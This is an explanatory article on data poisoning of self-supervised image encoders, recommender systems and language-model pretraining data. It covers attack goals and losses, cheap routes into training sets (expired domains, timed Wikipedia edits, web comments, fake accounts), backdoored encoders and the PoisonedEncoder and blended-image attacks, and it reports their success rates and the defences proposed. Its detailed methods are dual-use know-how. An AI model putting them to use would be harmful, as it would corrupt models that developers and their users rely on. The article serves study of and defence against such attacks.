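# Data poisoning of self-supervised models and recommender systems

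## What is data poisoning, and how do models learn without labels?

Data poisoning is an attack on machine learning in which someone adds or alters training data to make the trained model behave as they want. A model learns its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer, so anyone who supplies some of the examples has some influence over that behaviour. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide to terms, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers used fake network traffic to mislead a program that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008, and the first backdoor in an image classifier came in 2017.

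Cinà, Grosse and colleagues observed in *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, that most of this research concerns classifiers that learn from labelled data, such as photographs that somebody has tagged "dog" or "stop sign". A self-supervised model instead computes its learning signal from the data itself, so developers can train it on millions of pictures that nobody has tagged. A recommender system learns what to show people from what its users click, buy and rate, and both kinds of model get much of their training data from strangers.

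An attacker can also leave the training data alone and alter an input to the finished model, for instance by putting stickers on a stop sign so that a car's vision model misidentifies it. Security researchers call this an evasion attack. The model itself is unchanged and still recognizes a clean stop sign, whereas poisoning changes the model and can cause errors even on unaltered inputs.

### What the attacker is after

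Poisoning attacks have one of three goals. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants to change the model's output for particular inputs without modifying those inputs. Cinà and colleagues give the example of a street-sign classifier that works normally except that it mistakes one particular stop sign for a speed limit sign. In a recommender, the target is an item. A seller might want a mediocre kettle to appear in more shoppers' recommendations, or a rival's kettle to disappear from them.

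A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a patch or pattern the attacker has chosen. For example, a face-recognition lock with a backdoor might open for anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses. Researchers have tried sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face-recognition systems. The attacker has to plant the association during training and present the trigger later. Vassilev and colleagues note that no other attack in the literature needs control over both the training data and the test data.

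Indiscriminate poisoning, also called an untargeted or availability attack, lowers a model's quality on all inputs. In the 2008 attack on spam filters, for example, the researchers wrote spam full of words that appear in legitimate mail. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to throw out legitimate mail, which makes a filter useless if it happens often enough.

Indiscriminate poisoning is also the easiest to notice, because it lowers the accuracy figures developers watch. A targeted attack or a backdoor leaves those figures almost unchanged, so a model can pass every routine test and still be poisoned. The motives differ too. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, associate general sabotage with a platform's competitors and promoting individual items with their vendors.

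The crudest way to poison a classifier trained on labelled data is to falsify the labels. If enough stop signs are labelled "speed limit", the classifier learns the error. When the data has no labels, the attacker has to manipulate the signal that the model derives from the data, and that signal depends on the training method.

### Learning from two crops of one picture

Contrastive learning is a form of self-supervised learning that trains a model to place two views of the same example close together in feature space and different examples far apart. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) describes one version, SimCLR.

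The program trains on batches of N pictures. It cuts two random crops from each picture, stretches them back to full size, distorts their colours and blurs them, so a batch yields 2N views. Two views of the same picture form a positive pair, and the other 2(N − 1) views in the batch serve as negatives for that pair. A batch of 8,192 pictures therefore gives each pair 16,382 negatives. The colour distortion is important. Crops of one photograph tend to have similar colours, and Chen and colleagues suspected that without this step a network could match them by colour alone and learn little about their content.

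Each view then goes through an encoder, a network that turns an input into a list of numbers called its features or embedding. SimCLR's encoder outputs 2,048 numbers. A small second network, the projection head, reduces them to 128 for the comparison, and the developers discard it after training. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

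What remains is to turn the similarities into a loss, a single number that measures how badly the encoder is doing and that training makes smaller by adjusting the encoder. For a view with similarity $s^{+}$ to its partner and similarities $s_1, \ldots, s_M$ to M negatives, the InfoNCE loss is

$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp(s^{+}/\tau)}{\exp(s^{+}/\tau) + \sum_{k=1}^{M} \exp(s_k/\tau)}$$

where τ, the temperature, is a constant that the developer sets and log is the natural logarithm. The name comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), which treats the fraction as a prediction: the probability that the model assigns to the true partner among all the candidates.

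Suppose the temperature is 0.5, the positive has a similarity of 0.9, and two negatives have similarities of 0.1 and 0.0. Dividing by the temperature gives 1.8, 0.2 and 0. The exponentials are about 6.05, 1.22 and 1.00, which add up to 8.27. The positive's share of that total is 6.05/8.27, or 0.73, so the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If an untrained encoder gave the positive a similarity of only 0.1, the same as the first negative, the loss would be about 1.04.

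The gradient formula in Chen and colleagues' paper gives the strength of each adjustment. The pull towards the partner is (1 − 0.73)/0.5, or about 0.54, and the pushes away from the two negatives are about 0.30 and 0.24. A lower temperature concentrates the push on the negatives most like the view. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the push on the closer negative from 1.2 to 2.7 times the push on the other.

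The procedure treats two crops as a positive pair because they come from the same file, regardless of what the picture shows. This is reasonable for an ordinary photograph, since two crops of a dog on a lawn will show some mixture of dog and lawn. But whoever composes the picture decides what the two crops can contain, so an attacker can choose contents that training will then pull together.

An encoder turns images into features but doesn't label them. To build a system that reads street signs, a developer runs a modest set of labelled signs through the encoder and trains a small downstream classifier on the resulting features. The encoder stays frozen, meaning that this training doesn't change it. The classifier can be as simple as a weighted sum of the features for each class, and it picks the class with the highest sum. Chen and colleagues used this method to reach 76.5 per cent accuracy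 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. That matched the score of ResNet-50, a common network design, trained entirely with labels, although their encoder was a ResNet-50 four times as wide. The method is still in use. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) describes the same pipeline, with the option of fine-tuning the encoder, which means continuing to train it on the labelled data.

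For an attacker this division of labour is convenient. Liu, Jia and Gong (2022), in *PoisonedEncoder*, point out that the labelled downstream data may be small, private and clean, while the pictures for the encoder come from an automatic crawl of the web. If a poisoned encoder places one stop sign among the speed-limit signs in feature space, a classifier that learned from perfectly correct labels is likely to call it a speed limit. Checking the labels will not reveal the problem. And since one encoder can serve many downstream tasks, one round of poisoning can reach several classifiers at once. (Encoders that learn from images with captions put the caption in the role of the second crop.)

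### Learning from clicks

A recommender starts from a record of who clicked on what. *BPR* (Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2012) sets out a widely used method for learning from this record. Clicks show only approval, and a user who has not clicked on a kettle may dislike it or may never have seen it. If a model treated every missing click as a refusal and fitted the data perfectly, it would give a score of zero to every item the user had not clicked on, and so could not rank those items. BPR therefore trains on comparisons. If a user clicked on item i and not on item j, the method assumes that the user prefers i to j.

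Each user and each item has a vector, a short list of numbers that training adjusts. An item's score for a user is the dot product of their vectors: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Writing $z_u$, $z_i$ and $z_j$ for the vectors of the user, the clicked item and the unclicked item, the BPR loss (for Bayesian personalised ranking) is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{BPR}} = -\log \sigma\left(z_u \cdot z_i - z_u \cdot z_j\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

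together with a penalty that keeps the vectors from growing large. Suppose that the user's vector is (1, 2), that of a clicked kettle (0.6, 0.7) and that of an unclicked toaster (0.4, −0.2). The scores are 2.0 and 0.0, and the loss is about 0.13. With the scores the other way round it would be about 2.13. Each training step moves the user's vector towards the clicked item and away from the unclicked one, and the step is larger when the model has the order wrong. After training, the system sorts the items by score for each user and shows the first K of them, the top-K list.

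BPR and InfoNCE come from different parts of the field but are closely related. Since σ(a − b) equals $e^a/(e^a + e^b)$, the BPR loss is the InfoNCE loss with a single negative, a temperature of 1, and dot products in place of cosine similarities. Both losses pull a recorded pair together at the expense of other pairs. A false pair is easier to record in a recommender, where a fake user (an account that the attacker controls) can click on an item, than in an image dataset, where the attacker has to hide the pair inside a picture.

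Self-supervised learning enters recommenders because clicks are scarce. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Learning for Recommender Systems*, explain that most users touch only a small fraction of the items on offer, and that a model can draw additional training signal from altered copies of the click data. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks*, write the usual combination as

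$$L = L_{\mathrm{BPR}} + \omega\, L_{\mathrm{InfoNCE}}$$

where the two views of each user or item come from differently altered data, and the weight ω sets how much the contrastive part counts. Sequential recommenders, which predict a user's next item from the order of earlier ones, can use self-supervised training as well.

### Keeping score

The poisoning rate is the attacker's share of the training examples or, for recommenders, the number of fake users relative to real ones. Cinà and colleagues class anything up to 10 per cent as small, which would be up to 100 million files in a collection of a billion web images. Recommender studies commonly limit the attacker to fake users equal to 1 per cent of the real ones, or 1,000 accounts on a platform with 100,000 real users. No fake user may have more clicks than the average real user.

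For classifiers, the usual measure of effect is the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that receive the output the attacker chose. If 100 pictures contain a trigger and the model assigns 80 of them to the attacker's chosen class, the rate is 80 per cent. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) reports that success varies substantially from one target to the next, so an average can make the same attack look strong or weak depending on which targets are chosen.

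For recommenders, the corresponding measure is the hit ratio, HR@K, which is the share of real users whose top K recommendations contain the target item. A target item that reaches the top 50 for 2,000 of 100,000 users has an HR@50 of 2 per cent. This can be a substantial gain for an obscure item, because its hit ratio starts near zero.

All these figures depend on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the victim's training data, model design and settings. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) also assumes the attacker knows the model's parameter values at every training iteration. Real attackers rarely know so much, but researchers assume they do in order to find the worst case, which is also the right test for a defence. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system beyond what they can learn through its ordinary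 interface.

The term "black-box" is used loosely, so two "black-box" results may assume attackers with very different knowledge. The black-box attacker of Wang and colleagues sees the recommender's click data and lacks only knowledge of the model. Vassilev and colleagues call this sort of partial knowledge "gray-box". The attacker in *PoisonedEncoder* doesn't know the encoder's training data, architecture, or loss function.

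Without full knowledge, most attackers work on a surrogate model, their own copy or imitation of the victim. They design the poison against the surrogate and hope that it also works on the victim. Reports on whether it does are mixed. Cinà and colleagues cite evidence that such transfer succeeds with high probability under mild conditions, but they also describe attacks that weaken when the attacker does not know the exact feature extractor. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* reports a severe loss of performance. In the recommender experiments of Wang and colleagues, the loss was modest. Against a contrastive recommender named SGL, their attack raised HR@50 from 0.01 per cent to 1.01 per cent with full knowledge, 0.89 per cent through a surrogate with the same base model, and 0.84 per cent through a surrogate with a different one. It seems safest to test transfer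 separately for each attack.

### One problem with two levels

Most of these attacks, whatever the victim, are attempts at the same optimisation problem. The attacker chooses the poison P. The victim trains on the clean data D together with P and ends up with parameters θ\*. The attacker's goal G is then scored on the trained model:

$$\max_{P}\; G\left(\theta^{*}(P)\right) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^{*}(P) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; L(D \cup P;\, \theta)$$

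The second expression means "the parameters that minimize the training loss L", where L may be InfoNCE, BPR or any other loss the victim uses. The attacker must keep P within a budget and often must also make the poison look harmless.

G depends on the attacker's goal. For indiscriminate poisoning, G is the model's error on clean inputs. For targeted poisoning, G is high when the chosen inputs get the attacker's outputs and all other inputs still get correct ones. A backdoor has the same G, except that the chosen inputs carry the trigger. An attacker who poisons an encoder does not control the downstream classifier, so they need a substitute for these measures. Liu and colleagues use the average cosine similarity between the target picture's features and those of reference pictures from the attacker's desired class. For a recommender, G can measure how highly the target items rank for real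 users.

The problem is easy to write down but very hard to solve exactly, because scoring a single candidate P means training a whole model. Chen and colleagues needed about an hour and a half on 128 cores of Google's specialised processors for one short SimCLR run. At that rate, trying a thousand candidates in sequence would take two months. Machine learning methods usually follow a gradient instead of trying candidates blindly, but here the gradient has to capture how changing one pixel of one poisoned picture would alter the result of an entire training run. Liu and colleagues list three obstacles in their setting: the attacker does not know the clean data, does not know the loss function, and faces a highly non-linear network.

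Recommenders add another difficulty for the attacker, because an account either clicks on an item or does not, so the attacker cannot adjust a click in small steps. There are about 4 × 10⁶¹ ways for a single fake user to click on 20 of 10,000 items. The problem is also hard when the data has labels. Choosing the best labels to flip in a training set is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently.

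Attackers therefore settle for approximate solutions. A published success rate is a lower bound on what an attacker with the same budget and knowledge could achieve, because a better search might find more damaging poison. Similarly, a failed attack may show only that the search was poor.

One common approximation alternates between the levels. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes an attacker who trains a model until it converges, improves the poison against that model, and trains again. A variant, back-gradient descent, avoids solving the training problem in full at every round. The method still takes a lot of computation, which *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) gives as the reason heuristics have become attractive. One such heuristic, feature collision, was designed for classifiers trained with labels on top of a frozen encoder. It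 adjusts a poisoned image until its features nearly match the target's, without taking training into account. To attack encoders, Liu and colleagues instead looked for images on which reducing the loss in the victim's ordinary contrastive training also brings the attacker's target and reference images together.

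## How can an attacker get data into the training set?

Most studies of data poisoning assume that the attacker can get poisoned data into the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested whether an outsider with little money could do so. They found one weakness in image datasets that consist of lists of web addresses, and another in the copies of Wikipedia that developers train on.

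### Buying expired domains

Many large image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses, without the images. LAION-400M, for example, lists addresses and captions for about 400 million pictures, because storing and republishing the pictures would raise problems of cost, privacy and copyright. Anyone who wants to train on it downloads the pictures from the original websites, perhaps years after the list came out. By then, some owners have stopped paying for their domain names, and an attacker can buy those names and put any picture at the listed addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the people who compiled the list and the people who download from it see different pictures.

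The attack is cheap. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 pictures, for $60 a year, and at least 0.05 per cent for $1,000. Older lists tend to be more exposed, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M, another list of captioned pictures, took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1 per cent of it for under $1,000.

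An attack on an old list matters only if people still download from it. To find out whether they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged requests over the following year. Each month, they counted at least ten downloads of LAION-400M and at least 29 of Conceptual Captions, a smaller dataset. Their server answered every image request with an error, so they poisoned nobody's data.

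The buyer of a domain can change the picture but not the caption on the list, so the attacker chooses addresses whose captions already suit the attack. To make a model label an unrelated picture "apple", the attacker puts that picture at 1,000 addresses whose captions mention apples. Carlini and colleagues simulated this on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images for each of ten target pictures, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset per target. The model they trained gave the attacker's label to six of the ten targets.

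The researchers also looked for signs that somebody had already carried out this attack, by searching for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed. In Conceptual Captions, the only match with visibly changed pictures belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. They found no match in LAION-400M, but they could have missed a small attack. About 180 million of the dataset's pictures had changed in some way since release, on more than four million domains, and they sampled only a few thousand of those domains.

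The proposed fix is a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anything in the file changes. The maintainer publishes the hash of each original picture, and the download program discards any picture that doesn't match. This blocks the substitution, but it also discards pictures that a website has only resized or compressed again. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more pictures, but an attacker can craft a picture that passes the check.

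Maintainers have partly adopted the fix. By the 2024 version of the paper, six datasets, including LAION-400M, came with hashes, and the most popular download program, img2dataset, could check them. But the check is optional, and three datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes. One of the paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked such protection.

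### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random time has little chance of ending up in a training set. Developers train on snapshots, complete copies of the site that Wikipedia publishes on a regular schedule. For the English edition, the copying begins on the 1st and 20th of each month and takes nearly a day. It runs through the articles in a fixed order and at almost the same pace each time, so an article copied five hours into the last run will be copied about five hours into the next. An edit made just before that moment stays in the snapshot for good, even if a volunteer removes it from the live site ten minutes later. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning.

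They estimated that an attacker could time an edit to within an hour of the copy, on average, and found that about 32 per cent of reversions took longer than an hour. After allowing for edits made too early or too late, they estimated that at least 6.5 per cent of malicious edits would reach the English snapshot. For other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent.

This figure is better read as the chance, about one in fifteen, that a single malicious edit succeeds. The paper presents it as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison, but Wikipedia would block an account that tried to vandalise millions of articles in a day. The researchers made no edits themselves, so the estimate relies on public logs of how quickly volunteers corrected other people's edits.

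They suggested that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order over 24 hours, which they calculated would protect 89.5 per cent of articles against an attacker who edits each one only once. They also suggested holding each snapshot for a day and applying any corrections that trusted editors make in that time. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the 2024 version of the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

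### Leaving comments on other people's pages

Language models are also self-supervised, since they learn by predicting the next word of ordinary text. Most of that text comes from archives such as Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, and only a small part comes from Wikipedia. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who doesn't own any of those web pages but can comment on some of them.

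They broke the journey into three steps. Of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, 3.4 per cent had a comment section. When they inserted poison into those comments, 71.9 per cent of it survived the conversion of the page to plain text. Of the pages that got this far, 5.5 per cent passed the filters of Dolma 3, an openly documented training set. The chance that poison aimed at a random page reaches the training data is the product:

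$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or 0.13 per cent. An attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would then have to try about 190,000 random pages. But a sensible attacker would skip the pages that have no comment section, and on the same figures that brings the number down to about 6,300.

The estimate is weakest at its first step. Graf and colleagues posted comments only on their own test copies of WordPress, the most common software for such pages, and inserted the rest into archived pages. Real websites have spam filters and moderators, so the true chance is probably lower. They also ruled out advertisements as a route, because scripts load ads after the page arrives and Common Crawl stores the page without running scripts.

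Poisoned data that reaches the training set may not have a lasting effect. Graf and colleagues trained small language models on data in which 0.1 per cent of the text favoured one company over a rival. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured company in 71.5 per cent of comparisons, against 52.5 per cent for a clean model. After further training on clean example conversations, these figures fell to 54.0 and 51.3 per cent.

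### Signing up as a user

An attacker can get data into a recommender's training set by opening fake accounts, since the platform collects training data from its own users and many platforms let anyone sign up. A fake user's clicks and reviews go into the same log as real ones, and the next round of training will include them unless the platform removes them. The attacker therefore doesn't have to guess which pages a crawler will visit. A typical experiment uses a thousand fake accounts, which is plausible on a platform that doesn't check who is signing up.

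Unlike the builder of a web dataset, a recommender platform can see when an account opened, how quickly it clicks and which other accounts behave the same way. It can also delete an account's whole history before training. The attacker's main difficulty is therefore getting past this screening, which most academic experiments leave out.

Organised fake activity exists. A spokesperson for the discussion site Reddit said in AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) that recent improvements in detection were blocking 23 million views of spam a day and had caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments. These are the company's own figures, and they cover only what it caught. They don't show whether any fake activity changed what Reddit recommended to its users.

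Real people can also coordinate their votes. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 25 Reddit communities, found members of a pro-AI community calling for coordinated voting in their dispute with opponents of AI. This is harder to detect than fake accounts because the insincere votes come from genuine accounts. The study did not measure how such voting affects recommendations.

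### Poison Fountain

Some people are now openly trying to poison AI models. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported the launch of the best-known project, Poison Fountain, in January 2026. On its website, the organisers call machine intelligence a threat to humanity and say they intend to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Website owners who join set up their servers to recognise AI companies' crawlers and send them text and computer code, which Poison Fountain generates anew for every request.

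Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 of these responses and checked a sample of 322 by hand. About 68 per cent contained at least one error, such as an invented fact, a misused programming function or broken logic. The researchers then ran the output through public filters that developers use to clean training data. The filters for StarCoder2, a code model, passed 93.6 per cent of the poisoned code, against 95.0 per cent of ordinary code from GitHub. These filters examine the form of the code but don't check whether it works. A smaller share of the poisoned text passed, between 0.1 and 50.8 per cent depending on the filters.

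Very little of Poison Fountain's output seems to have reached an archive. In the six monthly crawls from January to June 2026, Common Crawl stored only 14 documents from Poison Fountain's own feed. Ten of them were code, and all ten passed the StarCoder2 filters. But StarCoder2 takes its code from repositories, not web pages, so someone would still have to upload the poisoned code to a repository. The one independent website that the researchers found serving Poison Fountain's output did not appear in Common Crawl. AI companies don't publish what their own crawlers store, so the amount there could be much larger.

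The evidence is firmer for Nepenthes, a crawler trap that generates an endless maze of linked nonsense pages to waste a crawler's time. Zhang and colleagues searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a public training set, and found one Nepenthes page. FineWeb's data ended in June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed. The study shows that such material can get into training data, but it gives no evidence that the material has damaged a model, because the researchers did not train one on either tool's output.

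### Did Reddit users poison DuckDuckGo?

A Reddit community called r/poisonai, which has 46,000 followers according to AdNews, writes false stories for AI systems to pick up. It appeared to succeed in June 2026, when the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI-generated summaries stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June, a story its members had been posting. AdNews wrote that DuckDuckGo's language model had "absorbed" the claim, which sounds like data poisoning.

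The timing suggests that the false summary came instead from retrieval, in which a search engine fetches web pages in response to a question and a model summarises them. The false story would then enter the model's input without changing its parameters. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, reported the summary on 25 June, 18 days after the supposed death. DuckDuckGo relies on other companies' models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku and Mistral Small 3, which both came out in 2025 and could not have learned in training about a death dated June 2026. Dellinger put the error down partly to the AI's poor handling of information from several sources, which also fits retrieval. One could test this by asking the same model the same question with search switched off.

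The blog post *Poisoning AI Training Data* describes a similar case, though its title is misleading. A journalist published a made-up article ranking himself as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, and leading chatbots were repeating the claim within 24 hours. A new model can't be trained and released that quickly, so these chatbots too must have found the article through search.

A search company can correct a false summary by dropping the page from its results, but a developer may have to retrain a poisoned model. The rabies posts could still end up in a future training set. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against r/poisonai because the community is clearly satire.

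### Publishing a tampered encoder

Some well-known attacks on self-supervised models don't involve planting data in somebody else's dataset. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) alters an already trained encoder to contain a backdoor, which downstream classifiers inherit just as they inherit the errors of a poisoned encoder. The attacker could be the company that trained the encoder or someone who republishes a tampered copy.

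Wang, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *DSBA*, describe a newer attack of this type, and its central loss, which follows BadEncoder, shows how much control the attacker has:

$$L = -\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x \in D_s} s\big(f'(x+\delta_x),\, z\big) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{|D_c|}\sum_{x \in D_c} s\big(f'(x),\, f(x)\big)$$

Here f is the clean encoder, f′ the tampered one, and s the cosine similarity. The first term adds a trigger δ to each image x from the attacker's own collection and pulls the resulting features towards z, the features of the attacker's chosen class. The second term keeps the features of clean images close to those from the clean encoder, so that the tampered one passes ordinary tests. The constant λ balances the two aims. DSBA adds further terms to make the trigger hard to see and the altered features hard to detect.

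An attacker who can only add pictures to a dataset cannot choose this loss, because the victim does the training. The results that *DSBA* quotes for earlier attacks reflect the extra control. BadEncoder had a success rate of 99 per cent, while CTRL, which works through poisoned data, had 61.90 per cent in one test. The comparison is weak evidence of which attack is more dangerous, because the two attackers need different access. *DSBA* states that its attack applies only when customers take an encoder from an untrusted source. A developer who trains an encoder in-house avoids that risk but remains exposed to poisoned pictures from the web.

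## How can unlabelled images make a model misread one chosen picture, or all pictures?

Contrastive learning trains a model to represent any two crops of the same image file similarly, whatever the file contains. Liu and colleagues used this to build PoisonedEncoder, an attack that makes a downstream classifier misread one chosen picture. Another kind of attack adds faint noise to a whole dataset and lowers accuracy across all pictures.

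### Joining two pictures into one

Suppose an attacker wants a street-sign classifier to label one photograph of a stop sign as a speed limit sign. They need that photograph (the target) and some pictures of speed limit signs (the references). Liu and colleagues used 50 references. The references don't have to come from the downstream developer's training data, so the attacker can collect them anywhere. The attacker makes each poisoned picture by joining the target to a randomly chosen reference, with the target on the left, right, top or bottom.

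The victim then trains as usual. The training program cuts two random crops from each joined picture, treats them as a positive pair, and moves their features closer together. Sometimes one crop shows the stop sign and the other shows the speed limit sign, so the features of the two signs move closer together. After many repetitions with different references, the target's features lie among those of speed limit signs in general, and a downstream classifier is likely to misread the target.

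In the two-level problem described earlier, the attacker's score is the average similarity between the target t and the references r in a set R:

$$\max_{P}\; \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} s\big(f_{\theta^{*}(P)}(t),\, f_{\theta^{*}(P)}(r)\big)$$

Here f with the subscript θ\*(P) is the encoder trained on the poisoned data. With joined pictures, the attacker doesn't have to compute the gradient of this score through the victim's training run. The InfoNCE loss falls as the similarity of a positive pair rises. When one crop shows t and the other shows r, that similarity is roughly what the attacker wants to maximise, so the victim improves the attacker's score by reducing their own loss. The match is only approximate, because the crops show distorted parts of the two pictures and the encoder must also fit the rest of the dataset.

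Crops rarely separate the two pictures completely. In the experiments, each crop covered between 8 and 100 per cent of the poisoned picture. If the crops are square and their areas are spread evenly over that range, about one pair in 600 will fall entirely in opposite halves. With 500 poisoned pictures and 300 passes through the data, this would happen about 250 times in a training run. Much of the effect therefore probably comes from pairs in which one crop shows mostly the target and the other mostly the reference.

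### An earlier attack with blended pictures

A forerunner of PoisonedEncoder targeted semi-supervised learning, which trains a classifier on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Modern methods start with the labelled pictures, guess labels for the others, and then train on the confident guesses as if they were real labels. Labels therefore spread from labelled pictures to similar unlabelled ones. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed that an attacker can make a label spread to the wrong picture.

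The attacker takes a labelled picture x′ of the class they want and the target x\*, and adds a series of blends to the unlabelled data:

$$x_{\alpha} = (1-\alpha)\,x' + \alpha\,x^{*}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

At α = 0 the blend is the labelled picture x′, and at α = 1 it is the target. The model learns the label of x′ and guesses the same label for the blend most like it. Training on that guess leads the model to give the next blend the same label, and so on towards the target. In one run that Carlini tracked, the model gave the target the wrong label after about 80 passes through the data.

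The label can fail to spread where the blends are too far apart, so their spacing matters. Carlini tried eleven spacings against FixMatch, one of the most accurate semi-supervised methods, with poison equal to 0.1 per cent of the unlabelled data. The best spacing, which placed blends three times as densely near the labelled picture as near the target, succeeded in seven of eight attempts, while the worst never succeeded.

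Across three datasets and three leading methods, the attack succeeded in 67 per cent of attempts with 0.1 per cent poison and in 91 per cent with 0.5 per cent. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, 0.1 per cent is about 50 pictures. Each combination of dataset, method and poisoning rate had only eight attempts, but Carlini also trained 1,600 models on different pairs of pictures, shortening the training to save time. The attack succeeded in 51 per cent of these, ranging from 25 per cent when the attacker wanted the label "horse" to 85 per cent for labels such as "bird". Carlini could not explain why some pictures were much easier to attack than others.

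More accurate training methods were also more vulnerable. The attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time against the three leading methods, but rarely against four older ones that reached only about 60 per cent accuracy. When Carlini trained the leading methods to a lower accuracy, the attack worked less often against them. He suggested that better methods extract more from unlabelled data, including the poison. If so, improving the training methods will not remove the weakness.

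The basic attack requires the attacker to know at least one picture in the labelled training set. Without that knowledge, and with 1 per cent poison, the model still mislabelled the target every time, but it gave the label the attacker wanted in only about half of the attempts.

Carlini expected self-supervised learning to be vulnerable to similar attacks. But a chain of blended images was designed to exploit guessed labels, and contrastive training doesn't use any.

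### How often the joined pictures worked

Liu and colleagues compared PoisonedEncoder with Carlini's blends and with Witches' Brew, an attack designed for classifiers trained on labelled data. They trained encoders with SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, with poison making up 1 per cent of each dataset (500 and 1,000 pictures respectively). They then trained downstream classifiers to recognise animals and vehicles (STL10), tell whether a person is wearing a face mask (Facemask), and identify land use in satellite pictures (EuroSAT). Each trial used one target and one wrong class, both chosen at random. The table gives the number of successes in ten trials.

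| Encoder's training data | Downstream task | PoisonedEncoder | Carlini's blends | Witches' Brew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL10 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Facemask | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | EuroSAT | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | STL10 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Facemask | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | EuroSAT | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Ten trials are too few to estimate any single success rate precisely. Eight successes in ten, for instance, are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. The ranking is more reliable, because PoisonedEncoder came first in all six settings and succeeded in 43 of 60 trials, against 27 for the blends and three for Witches' Brew. Witches' Brew may not have caused its three successes, because the clean classifiers also make mistakes. If those mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong classes, about two targets in 60 would receive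 the attacker's chosen class by chance.

The similarities follow the same order. For encoders trained on CIFAR-10 and targets from STL10, the average similarity between target and references was 0.18 without an attack, 0.26 with Witches' Brew, 0.46 with the blends and 0.69 with PoisonedEncoder. Witches' Brew did badly even though Liu and colleagues gave it a clean encoder and the victim's loss function, neither of which PoisonedEncoder needs. However, they had to adapt the other two attacks to contrastive learning, and a different adaptation might work better.

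The attack doesn't depend much on the details of training. It also worked against MoCo, another contrastive method that uses random crops, and against two other network designs. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded in eight trials out of ten when it used all four ways of joining the pictures, and in four to six when it used only one. An unsuitable learning rate, which produced a worse encoder, reduced the eight successes to five. That fits Carlini's finding that better-trained models are easier to poison.

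An attacker can pursue several tasks at once, but needs more poisoned pictures to do so. When Liu and colleagues attacked three tasks together, with poison equal to 1 per cent of the dataset for each, success was about the same as when they attacked each task separately. It fell when the three tasks shared 1 per cent.

Accuracy on other pictures hardly changed. In a typical comparison, the STL10 classifier scored 71.8 per cent with a clean encoder and 71.5 per cent with a poisoned one. The largest differences were gains of about three to four percentage points on EuroSAT, which probably reflect ordinary variation between training runs.

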